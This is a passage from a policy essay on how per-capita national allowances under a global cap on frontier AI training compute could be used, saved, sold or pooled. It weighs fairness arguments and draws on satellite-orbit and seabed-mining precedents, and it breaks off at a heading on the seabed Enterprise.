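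Some countries are so close to a threshold that the choice of population figures matters. Germany has 83.6 million people and would need 83.0 million if N were 100. But its population is shrinking by about 430,000 a year while the world's is growing, so it would drop below the threshold in about seven months. Tanzania would rise above it in about seven years at current growth rates. The UN Population Division says its latest official figures are still those in the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, in which every number after 2023 is a projection. A treaty would have to specify which edition to use and how often to update the shares. It would also have to define what counts as a country, since the 102 in the table include Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations.

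### What N might be

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, or about 20 new ones in 2026. If the minimum run were 10^26 FLOP, a cap that left this activity unchanged would have an N of at least 20. N would be higher in practice, because a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as five minimum runs.

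There are also reasons to expect smaller training runs. The projection assumed that past growth in training computation would continue, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than 10^26 FLOP. A cap intended to slow AI development would presumably also allow less training than companies do now. An N between 10 and 50 seems a reasonable guess for a first treaty, and would let two to eight countries train alone.

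N would not stay constant, though. Suppose the cap stays fixed in FLOP and better methods cut the computation needed for today's frontier capability to a third each year. An N of 10 would become 30 after one year, 90 after two and 270 after three. The number of countries with enough permission would rise from 2 to 4, 17 and 50, but they would only be matching today's frontier.

The outcome is different if "frontier" means close to the leader. Epoch AI counts a model as near the largest if it took more than a tenth as much computation. If India put its whole 17.8 percent of the cap into one run, a country would need more than 1.78 percent to stay near it. That share corresponds to 148 million people, and only eight countries have that many. The size of the cap doesn't change this. If a pool with 40 percent of the cap did a single run, the threshold would be 4 percent, and only India, China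 and the United States could keep up alone. A treaty could stop large runs from raising the threshold by setting a ceiling on single runs. If the ceiling were at or somewhat above the minimum run, small countries could still pool to reach it.

The authority also needs a way to recognise a frontier model. It could use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. Kaplan finds loss very useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A minimum run defined by loss alone would therefore leave out the reinforcement learning computation that a competitive model needs.

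### Saving permission for later years

If the treaty lets countries keep unused permission, a small country can eventually train alone. Accumulating enough for one run takes P / (N × p) years. At N = 100, a country of 10 million people would receive 12 percent of a run each year and could train once every 8.3 years. The United Kingdom would need 14 months. At N = 10, the United States would need almost two and a half years, and the country of 10 million would need 83 years.

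Over an eight-year wait, permission saved in FLOP loses value if the minimum run grows. Epoch AI's median scenario extends a historical trend in which the computation used for the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. If the cap and the minimum run both grew at that rate, N would stay at 100, but the country's savings would lose more than three quarters of their value every year and never exceed about 15 percent of the current minimum run. Even at growth of 14 percent a year, they would never quite reach a full run. The treaty could avoid this by recording savings as a percentage of the cap, which would keep the wait at 8.3 years.

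If the cap stays fixed and the country only wants to match today's frontier, it could do so after about a year and a half of saving, with requirements falling threefold a year. Without saving, a single year's allowance would be enough in just under two years. Better methods close most of the gap, so saving gets the country there only about five months sooner.

The rate of improvement is disputed. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the computation needed to match a level somebody has already reached falls sixtyfold each year. At that rate the country would wait less than eight months. But one reader objected that the result depends mainly on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so these models are easy to beat with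 far less. A country planning its own programme should probably not count on a sixtyfold yearly fall.

Saving is also a problem for the authority. At N = 100, countries acting alone would leave 39 runs' worth of permission unused every year. After five years they would have saved 195 runs, almost twice the yearly cap, and could use them all at once. If governments adopted the cap to slow AI down, they would probably want to make savings expire or limit how much a country could use in one year.

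A small country could get a current model sooner by borrowing from its compute shares for future years. It would then not be allowed to train another for the next eight years. The other countries would have to trust it not to leave the treaty once the model was finished.

### Chips for the run

The number of chips needed for a run is

FLOP in the run / (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds available).

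Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The table shows the number of H100-equivalents needed for runs of different sizes, and how long each run would take on all 123,000 of Europe's.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Time on Europe's 123,000 |
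|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 24 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 118 days |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 235 days |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 480,000 | 353 days |

The earlier estimate of 12,000 chips for 10^26 FLOP assumed 8-bit arithmetic, half of peak speed and a run ten days longer. The LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, but at 40 percent of peak speed, and estimates that 200,000 H100s would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. A government without experience of large training runs would be wise to plan with the slower 16-bit figures.

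Europe has more than enough chips in total to pass this test for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A quarter of them would need about 94 days, leaving the rest free for other work. But its individual clusters are too small, as Andersson Lipcsey and Negele note, so Europe passes only if distributed training works at that scale. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy all of Europe's chips for nearly eight months.

A country that is short of chips can partly compensate by training for longer. About 8,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, although other developers would have advanced in the meantime.

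Some countries would have enough chips for a large training run before they had saved enough allowance for it. Epoch AI's upper estimate for the end of 2025 was 16 million working H100-equivalents worldwide. If 18 percent of them were outside the United States and China, a country of 10 million people with the average number of chips per person for that group would have about 4,400. It could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 22 months but would need 8.3 years to save the allowance at N = 100. A country of the same size with a tenth as many chips would need 18 years of computing, so its lack of chips would delay it longer than its allowance would. Pooling allowances would help the first country, but the second has a greater need for hardware.

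### Chips for a research programme

The test is much harder to pass if a country wants to develop frontier models continually. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI used 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic at least a million and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Europe's 123,000 is closer to the roughly 100,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The comparison is rough because the European count is evidently narrower.

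The companies' totals also include chips that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose independently audited figures on how they divide their computation, and then move some of it away from capabilities research. The hypothetical company in the paper's example uses 64 percent of its computation for such research and 19 percent for customers. If xAI divided its chips in the same way, about 400,000 would go to capabilities research, still more than three times Europe's stock.

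A country could start with a smaller programme, but the spending needed to keep up is growing quickly. A tenth of Anthropic's compute spending is now nearly $4 billion a year. At the fourfold yearly growth that You reports, it would be nearly $16 billion the next year.

The next table compares the three tests for N = 20 and a minimum run of 10^26 FLOP. The standard for the research programme is xAI's 600,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest of the three companies' figures and so the easiest to meet. The table treats Europe, excluding Russia, as a single pool.

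| | Runs a year that the allowance covers | Chips for one run in 90 days | Chips for a research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.4: passes | passes | passes |
| India | 3.6: passes | uncertain | probably fails |
| United States | 0.8: fails | passes | passes |
| Europe | 1.4: passes | passes if its sites can work together | fails |
| Nigeria | 0.6: fails | almost certainly fails | fails |

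China passes all three tests because it has roughly 10 percent of world capacity, or more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although these are spread over many organisations. The United States fails only the permission test, and a partner with a small allowance, such as Mexico with 1.6 percent of the world's people, could make up the shortfall.

The tests would interact if the cap covered experiments as well as final runs. If experiments took four times as much computation as the final run, each frontier model would use up five minimum runs. An N of 100 would then act like an N of 20, and the number of countries able to train alone would drop from 19 to 2. Failed runs would also reduce the number. If one run in four failed, only 15 countries could expect a successful run every year at N = 100. A government should therefore settle what the authority counts before it works out whether its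 allowance is large enough.

### An example with five countries

Suppose countries A, B, C, D and E hold 3.4, 2.9, 2.6, 1.0 and 0.7 percent of the global cap, and a minimum run uses 5 percent, so N is 20. The countries are invented, but their shares are close to those of Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Germany and Italy. Unused permission expires at the end of each year, and no other country joins them. None of the five can do a run alone.

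| Members of the pool | Combined share of the cap | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.3% | 1 |
| A and C | 6.0% | 1 |
| B and C | 5.5% | 1 |
| A, D and E | 5.1% | 1 |
| B, D and E | 4.6% | 0 |
| A, B, C and D | 9.9% | 1 |
| All five | 10.6% | 2 |

Any two of the three larger countries, A, B and C, can do a run together, so none of them depends on a particular partner. A can also do a run with just D and E, but neither B nor C can. A, D and E together have almost no compute to spare for the overhead of a distributed run.

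The pool can do a second run only if every member takes part. Without E, the total is 9.9 percent, enough for only one run, so a country that contributes 0.7 percent of the cap can halve the pool's output by leaving. A, B, C or D could do the same, which will matter when the members divide votes and benefits.

E has this influence because permission expires. If the other four could save unused permission, they would do one run in the first year and carry over 4.9 percent. In the second year they would have 14.8 percent, enough for two runs with 4.8 percent left. Their reserve would shrink by 0.1 percentage points a year, so they could do two runs without E in each of the 49 years after the first.

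## Deciding whether fairness requires a joint project

If the global cap allows between 10 and 50 minimum runs a year, between two and eight countries can train a frontier model alone. Every other country has permission for only part of a run. It is tempting to conclude that fairness requires these countries to pool. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. Every person has an equal claim to the permitted frontier training, so countries have claims in proportion to their populations.
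2. A claim is worthless if its holder cannot use it.
3. A country with less than one run's worth of allowance can use it only by pooling.
4. Equal claims should be worth the same to the people who hold them.
5. Therefore, equity requires countries with small allowances to pool.

### Claims in proportion to population

In *Dividing the Indivisible*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1994) distinguishes three principles for a fair division. Parity gives every claimant the same. Proportionality gives more to claimants who, for instance, need more or have contributed more. Priority ranks the claimants and serves whoever ranks first. In his book *Equity*, Young examines how societies apply such principles, for example when they allocate donated kidneys.

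A per-capita allowance divides the cap in proportion to population. India and Pakistan divided the cash in the bank roughly this way when they separated in 1947, and India received 82.5 percent. Permit schemes have often followed past use instead. Young's examples are the sulphur dioxide permits of American power stations and the 1987 Montreal agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If permission to train followed past use, the United States would receive most of the cap. A treaty with per-capita shares would already have rejected that principle, so its members can take equal claims per person as settled, though outsiders might not.

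Members could disagree about what people have an equal claim to. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of scarce medical treatment. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient's claim is stronger than an old patient's. If they have a claim only to a doctor's attention, the two claims are equal. Similarly, people might have a claim to a training run, to the income from one, to the use of the finished model, or to a say in its development. Whether a country needs a pool depends heavily on which of these claims people have.

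### What part of a run is worth

A country cannot do much on its own with 0.3 of a training run, but its allowance isn't worthless. Young points out that people who call a thing indivisible usually mean that it loses much of its value when divided. Half a run might still produce a model seven or eight months behind the frontier.

A fraction of a training run can also be worth a lot to a country that already has most of one. At N = 20, for instance, the United States has about five-sixths of a run and would presumably pay Nigeria or Mexico well for the remaining sixth.

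A small country's allowance becomes nearly worthless only if the treaty forbids countries to sell, save or pool their allowances. Such a treaty would be unfair to small countries, but lifting any one of these bans would make their allowances worth something, and allowing pooling is only one of the options.

### Ten runs without a pool

Young lists eight ways two heirs could deal with a Picasso painting. They could cut it in half, toss a coin, take turns, hang it on a shared staircase, give it away, sell it and split the money, compensate whoever goes without, or let the heir with the best claim have it. Most of these would work for training runs too.

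Suppose that N is 10. The table shows what five countries would get in a year under four of the methods. The income figures are based on an illustrative price of $1 billion for each permission to do a run.

| | Allowance (runs) | Lottery: chance of a run | Taking turns: one run every | Sale: yearly income | Common ownership: share of all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.8 | one certain, 78% for a second | 7 months | $1.8 billion | 17.8% |
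| United States | 0.42 | 42% | 2.4 years | $420 million | 4.2% |
| Nigeria | 0.29 | 29% | 3.5 years | $290 million | 2.9% |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | 8% | 12 years | $84 million | 0.8% |
| Singapore | 0.007 | 0.7% | 140 years | $7 million | 0.07% |

For the lottery, the authority would first give India and China one run each, because each has permission for a whole one. India would have 0.78 of a run left over and China about 0.7. Together with everyone else's fractions, these add up to eight runs. The authority could lay the fractions end to end along a line eight units long, pick a random point in the first unit, and mark that point and the same point in each of the other seven units. A country would get a run if a mark fell on its stretch of the line. Nigeria's stretch is 0.29 units long, so its chance would be 29 percent.

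With a new draw every year, Nigeria would have a 3 percent chance of winning nothing in ten years, compared with 42 percent for the United Kingdom and 93 percent for Singapore. Young finds that people rarely use lotteries when the stakes are high, because most people dislike risk and the losers resent the winner. In 1947 a British officer tossed a coin to divide the viceroy's ceremonial carriages between India and Pakistan, and India won the gold ones. The Pakistani representative was already so angry that the officer kept a leftover coachman's horn himself instead of tossing for it.

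Taking turns removes the luck, but countries would wait as long as if they saved their allowances, and a turn 140 years from now is hardly better than nothing. The differences from saving are that the world would do ten runs every year and no country could build up a huge reserve and use it all at once. The order of the turns would matter much more than it does when two heirs take turns with a painting, which one can return to the other undamaged. A country that trained early would keep the model and could leave the treaty before anyone else's turn came.

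A sale would bring everyone in the world the same amount, about $1.20 a year at the assumed price. Young describes a similar combination of equal shares and trade at the University of Louvain in Belgium, which split into a Flemish and a French-speaking university. The two halves took alternate volumes from the library shelves, which broke up encyclopaedias and sets of journals, and then swapped until they had complete sets again. A market in allowances would similarly let buyers combine enough of them for a whole training run. But the buyers would probably be the companies that already have the chips and the staff, so nearly all the training might take place in the United States and China.

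People may also object to selling some things at any price. Young reports an Austrian survey about where to put a toxic waste facility, in which 62 percent thought a lottery inappropriate and 84 percent rejected paying another country to take the waste. But 93 percent approved of some compensation for the host community, most of them preferring something like a hospital to cash, and 53 percent approved of choosing the site on technical grounds. The comparison with training runs is limited, because a waste facility is a burden and not a benefit. Applied to AI, these preferences would let the most capable developers do the training and give everyone else something in kind, such as the use of the models.

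Common ownership of all ten runs would amount to a pool with every country as a member, but common ownership can also take other forms. Under the 1959 treaty on Antarctica, the countries with claims there agreed to use the continent only for science and not to develop its resources. For the deep seabed, negotiators in the 1970s devised a rule that requires a mining company to prepare two sites and lets an international enterprise acting for the developing countries pick one. A compute treaty could similarly require any developer that wants a run to prepare two, with the data, code and chips for both, and to hand over whichever one the smaller countries chose. The developer would have good reason to prepare both equally well, and the smaller countries would get some of the know-how that an allowance does not provide.

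Finally, countries could leave the runs unused. If only the eight runs that no country can do alone lapsed, India and China would be the only countries training. Every country would be in the same position only if India and China held back too.

A country can use a small allowance without joining a pool. A lottery or a rota lets some countries do a whole run in any given year, and a sale gives all of them income. Of these methods, only common ownership gives every country a part in every run.

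### What a lottery does for the losers

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. As Piller explains, this makes fairness purely a matter of how one claimant fares relative to others. If two patients have equal claims to a medicine and there is only one dose, giving it to neither is perfectly fair. It is usually also wrong, because there is a separate requirement to satisfy claims. So the doctor should treat one patient and accept some unfairness. Drawing lots reduces the unfairness by giving both patients the same chance, which Broome describes as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", but some unfairness remains because only one gets the medicine.

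Tim Henning, another philosopher, objects that a chance of getting something is no substitute for getting it. A country that had a 29 percent chance and lost the draw has no model for its ministries to use. Piller replies that a lottery is partly fair simply because equal chances are one way of treating claimants equally, so Broome's argument does not depend on the chances being worth anything.

Nigeria would have no complaint about losing the draw if a chance at a training run were a full substitute for the run itself. But if Broome is right, some unfairness would remain, and Nigeria could reasonably ask for compensation, such as use of the winners' models.

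Broome also recommends weighted lotteries, in which stronger claims get better chances. Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible when the claims are very unequal. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a finger, he thinks nobody should draw lots, even at odds of 999 to 1. A treaty that followed Hooker would give the eight leftover runs to the countries with the largest leftover fractions. India and China would do two runs each, and the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh would do one each. These same eight countries, with 53 percent of the world's people, would do all the training every year. Russia would never get a run, though it has about four fifths as many people as Bangladesh. Piller agrees with Hooker about very unequal claims but favours a lottery when claims are close, which seems right for Russia and Bangladesh.

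Hooker's example fits Singapore and India less well. India's claim is bigger because more people share it, and none of them needs a model more than a Singaporean does. Another objection to weighted lotteries, which the philosopher Sharadin rejects, is that the strength of claims is hard to quantify. A treaty could at least use population as a measure.

But weighting by population treats people equally only in some respects. India is certain to get a run, while Singapore has a 0.7 percent chance. If each country divides the income from its model among its residents, the difference evens out, because India's income is split among far more people. It doesn't even out if residents use the model, because one person's use leaves the weights intact for everyone else. To give each person the same chance of living in a country with its own model, the lottery would have to give each country the same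 chance, which is about 5 percent for ten runs and roughly 200 countries. India would then get one run every twenty years on average, so it would be very unlikely to sign such a treaty.

Broome's theory also weakens the argument from equal worth to pooling. At N = 10, India and China can use their allowances alone and no other country can. The others could remove this inequality by pooling, or India and China could remove it by not training. The two remedies are about equally fair. Anyone who prefers pooling must therefore also believe that more frontier training does good on balance, and governments that adopted the cap out of fear may not.

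### Guaranteed access to other countries' models

A trained model can run in as many places as have suitable chips, so the treaty could let a few countries train and oblige them to let everyone else use the results. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest lower prices in poorer countries, subsidies and export financing as ways to widen access. For a government that mainly wants good models in its clinics and schools, such access would be cheaper and quicker than joining a new research programme. Market competition may itself provide much of this access, since prices for advanced models have been falling rapidly.

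A country that relies on access to foreign AI models depends on a foreign government not to cut it off. Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States blocked access from abroad to some of Anthropic's models, even for traditional allies. *Locked in*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, reports that the United States has also asked AI companies to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. If a close ally can be denied access, a poor country with nothing to offer in return should expect worse.

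Hosting the machines domestically is of limited help. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarises a Stanford study of the "sovereign AI" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to governments. The buyers gain control over where the system is located and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology. A treaty guarantee would be stronger if the users held a copy of the weights that they could keep running after a dispute, though the model would fall behind the frontier within months unless the developer kept sending new versions.

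### Shares in existing developers

A country could also buy part of a company that does the training. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more AI companies, probably American, sell shares to people and governments worldwide, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any single country. A share could carry one, ten or a thousand votes, depending on its class. The company might reserve the classes with more votes for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI.

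The host government would keep the power to block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise harder to break, the company could put data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort.

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's company shares and at 0.96 for an American national project in which every American had an equal stake, whereas it would be 0 for an equal per-capita allowance.

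Bostrom objects that more inclusive schemes, such as a project run by the United Nations, would probably not suit those who now hold the power and the money, could take a long time to negotiate, and would find it hard to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. He describes open global investment as "basically the status quo" and does not claim strong conviction in it. His objection about power and money would be weaker in a world with per-capita allowances, because the powerful countries would already have made the larger concession by accepting those allowances.

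A cap would also give poor countries something other than money to trade. At N = 10, Nigeria could trade its 0.29 of a run to an American developer for equity in the company. Unlike a cash sale, this would give Nigeria a stake in the developer's later success.

The shares might not come with any influence, though. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's plan for its stock market listing. A single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote, so a government that bought every share on offer still couldn't outvote the founders. Public shareholders would normally decide something only if most of the founders couldn't agree, because the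 founders' vote would then be split the same way as the public's.

Even the income may take a long time to arrive. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will burn billions of dollars in its first years as a public company and ask investors to be patient.

### What the allowance is for

A government that wants income can sell its allowance or exchange it for shares, and it will probably earn more that way than from a joint project that has to build a research programme first. A government that wants its residents to use good models needs only access to them, as long as it trusts the supplier. Neither government needs to pool its allowance, and each would do so only if the terms were better.

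A country may instead want a say in what developers build. It might care which languages a model handles well, which requests it refuses, how much testing comes before release, or whether anyone should train the next model at all. Neither cash nor the right to use a finished model gives a country influence over these decisions. Clare and colleagues make a related point about countries that want technological self-determination. Money gives these countries the most flexibility but may not address that concern, and access can create a dependence that the supplying country could exploit. They are best served by a share of the resources for developing AI themselves, but this form of help also worries security officials most because it spreads the ability to build dangerous systems.

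For a country with this aim, it is nearly true that only pooling makes a small allowance usable. A lottery or a rota would give the chosen country full control of a run, but at N = 10 the United Kingdom would wait twelve years on average, while a pool could start this year.

Singapore may have little say in a worldwide pool, since its share would be 0.07 percent. It might have more influence over frontier AI through a seat on the authority that administers the cap, if that authority set rules for every training run. A pool also replaces dependence on a foreign supplier with dependence on partners, one of which will host the data centre. That is probably an improvement if no single partner can cut the others off.

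### Keeping an allowance unused

The best reason to reject a duty to pool is that a country may want less frontier training in the world. If N is 10, the world does two runs a year when nobody pools and ten when everyone does. A duty to pool would therefore increase frontier training fivefold, under a treaty whose members presumably adopted it because they thought such training dangerous. A government that considers ten runs reckless can let its allowance expire unused. Compulsory pooling would remove that choice and use the country's allowance for something it opposes. Young, writing about trade, holds that freedom of choice includes the freedom to refuse exchanges that people find unjust, demeaning or exploitative. That freedom surely also covers exchanges they find dangerous.

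Neither a joint project nor the alternatives would help a government that wants a pause in frontier training. If it sold its compute allowance, the buyer would use it for training. Owning stock in a developer would give it a financial interest in more training. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* recounts critics' complaint that Bostrom's model does not build toward a pause. Bostrom agrees that people who want a pause would need a different proposal.

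A country's refusal to pool can eliminate a whole training run or have no effect, because runs come in whole numbers. In the five-country example, E can cut the number of runs from two to one by keeping its share, which is only 0.7 percent of the cap. If C then keeps its 2.6 percent as well, A, B and D still have 7.3 percent, which is enough for one run.

A, B, C and D each have a claim to their own allowance but not to E's, so any complaint that E deprived them of a run by staying out would be weak. It would be much stronger if E had already joined and they had bought chips relying on its promise.

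A harder objection comes from E's residents. The claims in the argument belong to people, so a government that lets the allowance expire gives up something some of its residents may want. But joining a pool overrides the residents who wanted restraint. Governments often make choices like this for divided populations, and it isn't obvious why the treaty should make this one for them.

Motives will sometimes be less principled. Piller mentions that two rival states might prefer that neither of them gets a prestigious project, even if they had equal chances of getting it. A government might hold back its allowance just to stop its neighbour from completing a run. The authority could hardly tell this apart from sincere caution, and the neighbour could look for another partner.

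Someone could still defend a duty to join on grounds other than fairness. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project over regulated private companies. Such a project would be more likely to hold a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time to manage the risks, although it could also concentrate power and slow innovation. This argument does not depend on allowances being small, and if it is sound, it applies most to the United States and China, since a project without them would not stop the race.

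### A right to pool, a duty to pool and a duty to help

A right to pool means that the treaty lets countries combine their allowances. The authority would add up the members' allowances and charge a joint run to all of them, and any ceiling on single runs would have to be at least as high as the minimum run. Equity strongly supports this right. Without it, and without a market, a cap with N = 10 would in practice allow only two runs a year. India and China would do one each and lose about one and a half runs' worth of allowance between them. The other countries, with 65 percent of the world's people, would lose about six and a half and do no runs. If governments want only two runs a year, they should set the cap at two and decide openly who gets them.

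Equity doesn't support a duty to pool, which would oblige a country to contribute even if it didn't want to. The country could get income or access in other ways, and it might have good reasons to want neither. A government may waive a claim that exists for its people's benefit, just as someone with a right to vote may choose not to.

At a minimum, other countries should not obstruct those that want to pool their compute shares, for instance by imposing export controls on chips. A duty to help would go further and might include money, staff training or time on existing machines.

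Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that rich countries already have a duty to help close the gap in AI. They base this on Articles 2(1) and 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which concern international cooperation and the benefits of scientific progress. They would judge an arrangement by who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain abilities of their own. But these articles are very general and don't require countries to supply a particular number of chips. The United States, which has most of the chips, signed the covenant in 1977 but has not ratified it. A compute treaty that relies on a duty to help should therefore specify the amounts and dates.

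A country also needs willing partners to use a right to pool. E may combine its allowance with any country that agrees, but A and B can do a run without E and might prefer not to share the model. The treaty could require every pool to admit any country that brings its allowance and pays its part of the costs. In the five-country example, A and B can do one run alone and all five countries can do two together, so admitting the other three would not reduce the training A and B are permitted to do. But A and B would have to share control of both runs.

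## How countries have combined national entitlements before

Nobody has yet held or pooled an allowance for computation, but governments have held treaty rights to satellite positions, seabed mining areas and greenhouse gas emissions. In each case, the rules let several countries use their rights together. Most countries have never used their satellite positions, and the shared seabed mining company has never mined anything, but the European Union comfortably met its joint emissions target.

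### A satellite position for every country

A geostationary satellite circles above the equator at the same rate as the Earth turns, so a dish on the ground can stay pointed at it. Satellites that are close together and use the same frequencies interfere with one another, which limits how many fit into this orbit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates their positions. ITU describes its usual procedure as "first come, first served", and a newcomer has to negotiate with the countries whose systems it might interfere with.

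Developing countries feared that the geostationary orbit would be full before they could afford a satellite, so in 1988 governments adopted a plan for certain frequencies, set out in Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations. ITU's *Fixed Satellite Plan* gives the plan's objective as "to guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access" to the orbit in those frequencies.

A country's entry in the plan is an allotment, which ITU defines as an orbital position, 800 megahertz of bandwidth and a service area covering the national territory. The number of allotments depends little on population. Nauru and India have one each, though Russia has three. Before a satellite can use an allotment, the country must convert it into an "assignment", which ITU then protects against systems that others file later.

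A communications satellite typically costs a few hundred million dollars, including launch, and Nauru has about 12,000 people. The allotment rules that applied until 2007 were meant to let neighbouring countries share money and expertise where a separate satellite for each would not pay. *Proposal for the Work of the Conference* (ITU, 2023), from Rwanda and South Africa, quotes these rules. Neighbours could agree on a "subregional system" that served only their own territories. They chose one or more orbital positions, preferably from their own allotments, and sent the details to ITU. Taking part could suspend some or all of a country's own allotment, so that the country didn't use the same right twice.

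A 2007 conference abolished this procedure. It merged subregional systems with "additional" systems, which go beyond the allotments, and dropped most of the restrictions on additional systems. A group of countries can still apply jointly for a satellite, but the application now goes through the same procedure as one for a commercial system that covers a third of the globe. Rwanda and South Africa attached statistics to their proposal on how countries used the new rules.

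| Type of filing, 2009 to August 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Conversion of an existing national allotment | 18 |
| Request by a new member for its first allotment | 7 |
| Additional system for the national territory | 45 |
| Additional system with wider or global coverage | 511 |

France alone made 132 of the 581 filings. Papua New Guinea made 30, including one for a satellite called AFRISAT at 3 degrees west. That position is about 150 degrees of longitude from Papua New Guinea and far below its horizon, so the satellite could only have served other countries. Many of these systems never came into being, and the ITU cancelled 307 entries over the same period. But until an entry lapses, usually after eight years, later applicants must avoid interfering with it. Rwanda and South Africa complain that a country wanting to convert its allotment using modern technology must queue behind all these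 filings. They proposed restoring the definition of subregional systems and strictly prohibiting countries from covering the same area from several positions.

### What happened to the unused positions

At the start of May 2023, only ten of the about 175 countries with allotments had a converted one, according to the tables in ITU (2023). They were Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Sudan had applied for conversion in 2011 and Mongolia in 2013, but ITU cancelled each entry about eight years later, presumably because no satellite had started operating.

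Some idle allotments have lost much of their value. The plan aims for a signal 21 decibels stronger than the combined interference, or about 126 times as strong. In the higher of the plan's two frequency ranges, Malawi's figure has fallen to minus 9 decibels, so the interference would be about eight times as strong as the signal. ITU attributes this to "implicit agreement", which means that it treats a country's silence as consent if the country doesn't answer in time when another asks to use nearby frequencies. Barbados, Burundi and Zimbabwe have suffered similar losses, though most allotments are still in fairly good condition.

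A compute treaty could easily have the same flaw. If the authority gave unclaimed allowances to whoever applied, the countries with the smallest administrations would probably lose the most. It would be safer to require a government's express consent before anyone else uses its allowance.

A country with an idle allotment may still have satellite service, because it can use other frequencies or rent capacity from an operator. The planned frequencies have also become less attractive, because the plan assumes ground antennas 2.7 or 5.5 metres across, which ITU notes are much larger than the widely used small terminals. A compute allowance in FLOP has the opposite problem, because each FLOP becomes more useful as methods improve.

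Countries have shared satellites through organisations such as Intelsat since the 1960s. In 2023, ITU's list for the planned frequencies included seven entries for Arabsat (which belongs to Arab governments), 13 for Eutelsat and three for Intersputnik. Côte d'Ivoire had filed four more, probably for RASCOM, an organisation of African governments based in Abidjan. RASCOM launched its first satellite in December 2007, but it soon developed a leak and had to be replaced in 2010.

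These systems are weak evidence that countries pooled their allotments. ITU's list also includes additional systems and systems that predate the plan, and all ten of Arabsat's filings between 2009 and 2022 were for additional systems. The governments evidently found it useful to share a satellite, but they may not have needed their national entitlements to do so.

An allotment also differs from a small compute share in that it is big enough for a whole satellite. Ten countries that launch one together need only one position and can leave the other nine unused. They pool their money and customers because none of them can fill a satellite alone. Countries that are each allowed a third of a training run have to combine their permissions before they can start. Appendix 30B is therefore a more useful precedent for countries that lack chips and money than for countries whose allowances are too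 small.

### Mining areas for developing countries

Parts of the ocean floor beyond national waters are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declares these resources the common heritage of mankind and gives an International Seabed Authority the job of administering them. The Convention reserves part of the seabed for developing countries because they had neither the ships nor the money to mine four or five kilometres down.

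Under the Convention's two-site rule, a rich country that wants to explore for nodules must propose an area large and valuable enough for two mines. The applicant divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its survey data (International Seabed Authority, 2024). Experts check the estimate, and the Authority's Council decides which part the applicant gets. The other part goes into a "site bank" for developing countries and the Enterprise, the Authority's mining company.

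By 2024, applicants had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule areas, more than twice the area of France. The survey data were often poor, with samples up to 100 kilometres apart. For two other types of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, applicants may offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of giving up an area immediately. Every applicant for sulphides chose to offer a stake, as did three of the four for crusts.

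Developing countries have used part of the site bank. Companies sponsored by Tonga, Nauru, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica hold exploration contracts for about 502,000 square kilometres, or 36 percent of the nodule areas contributed to it, while the Enterprise holds no exploration contracts.

### The Enterprise

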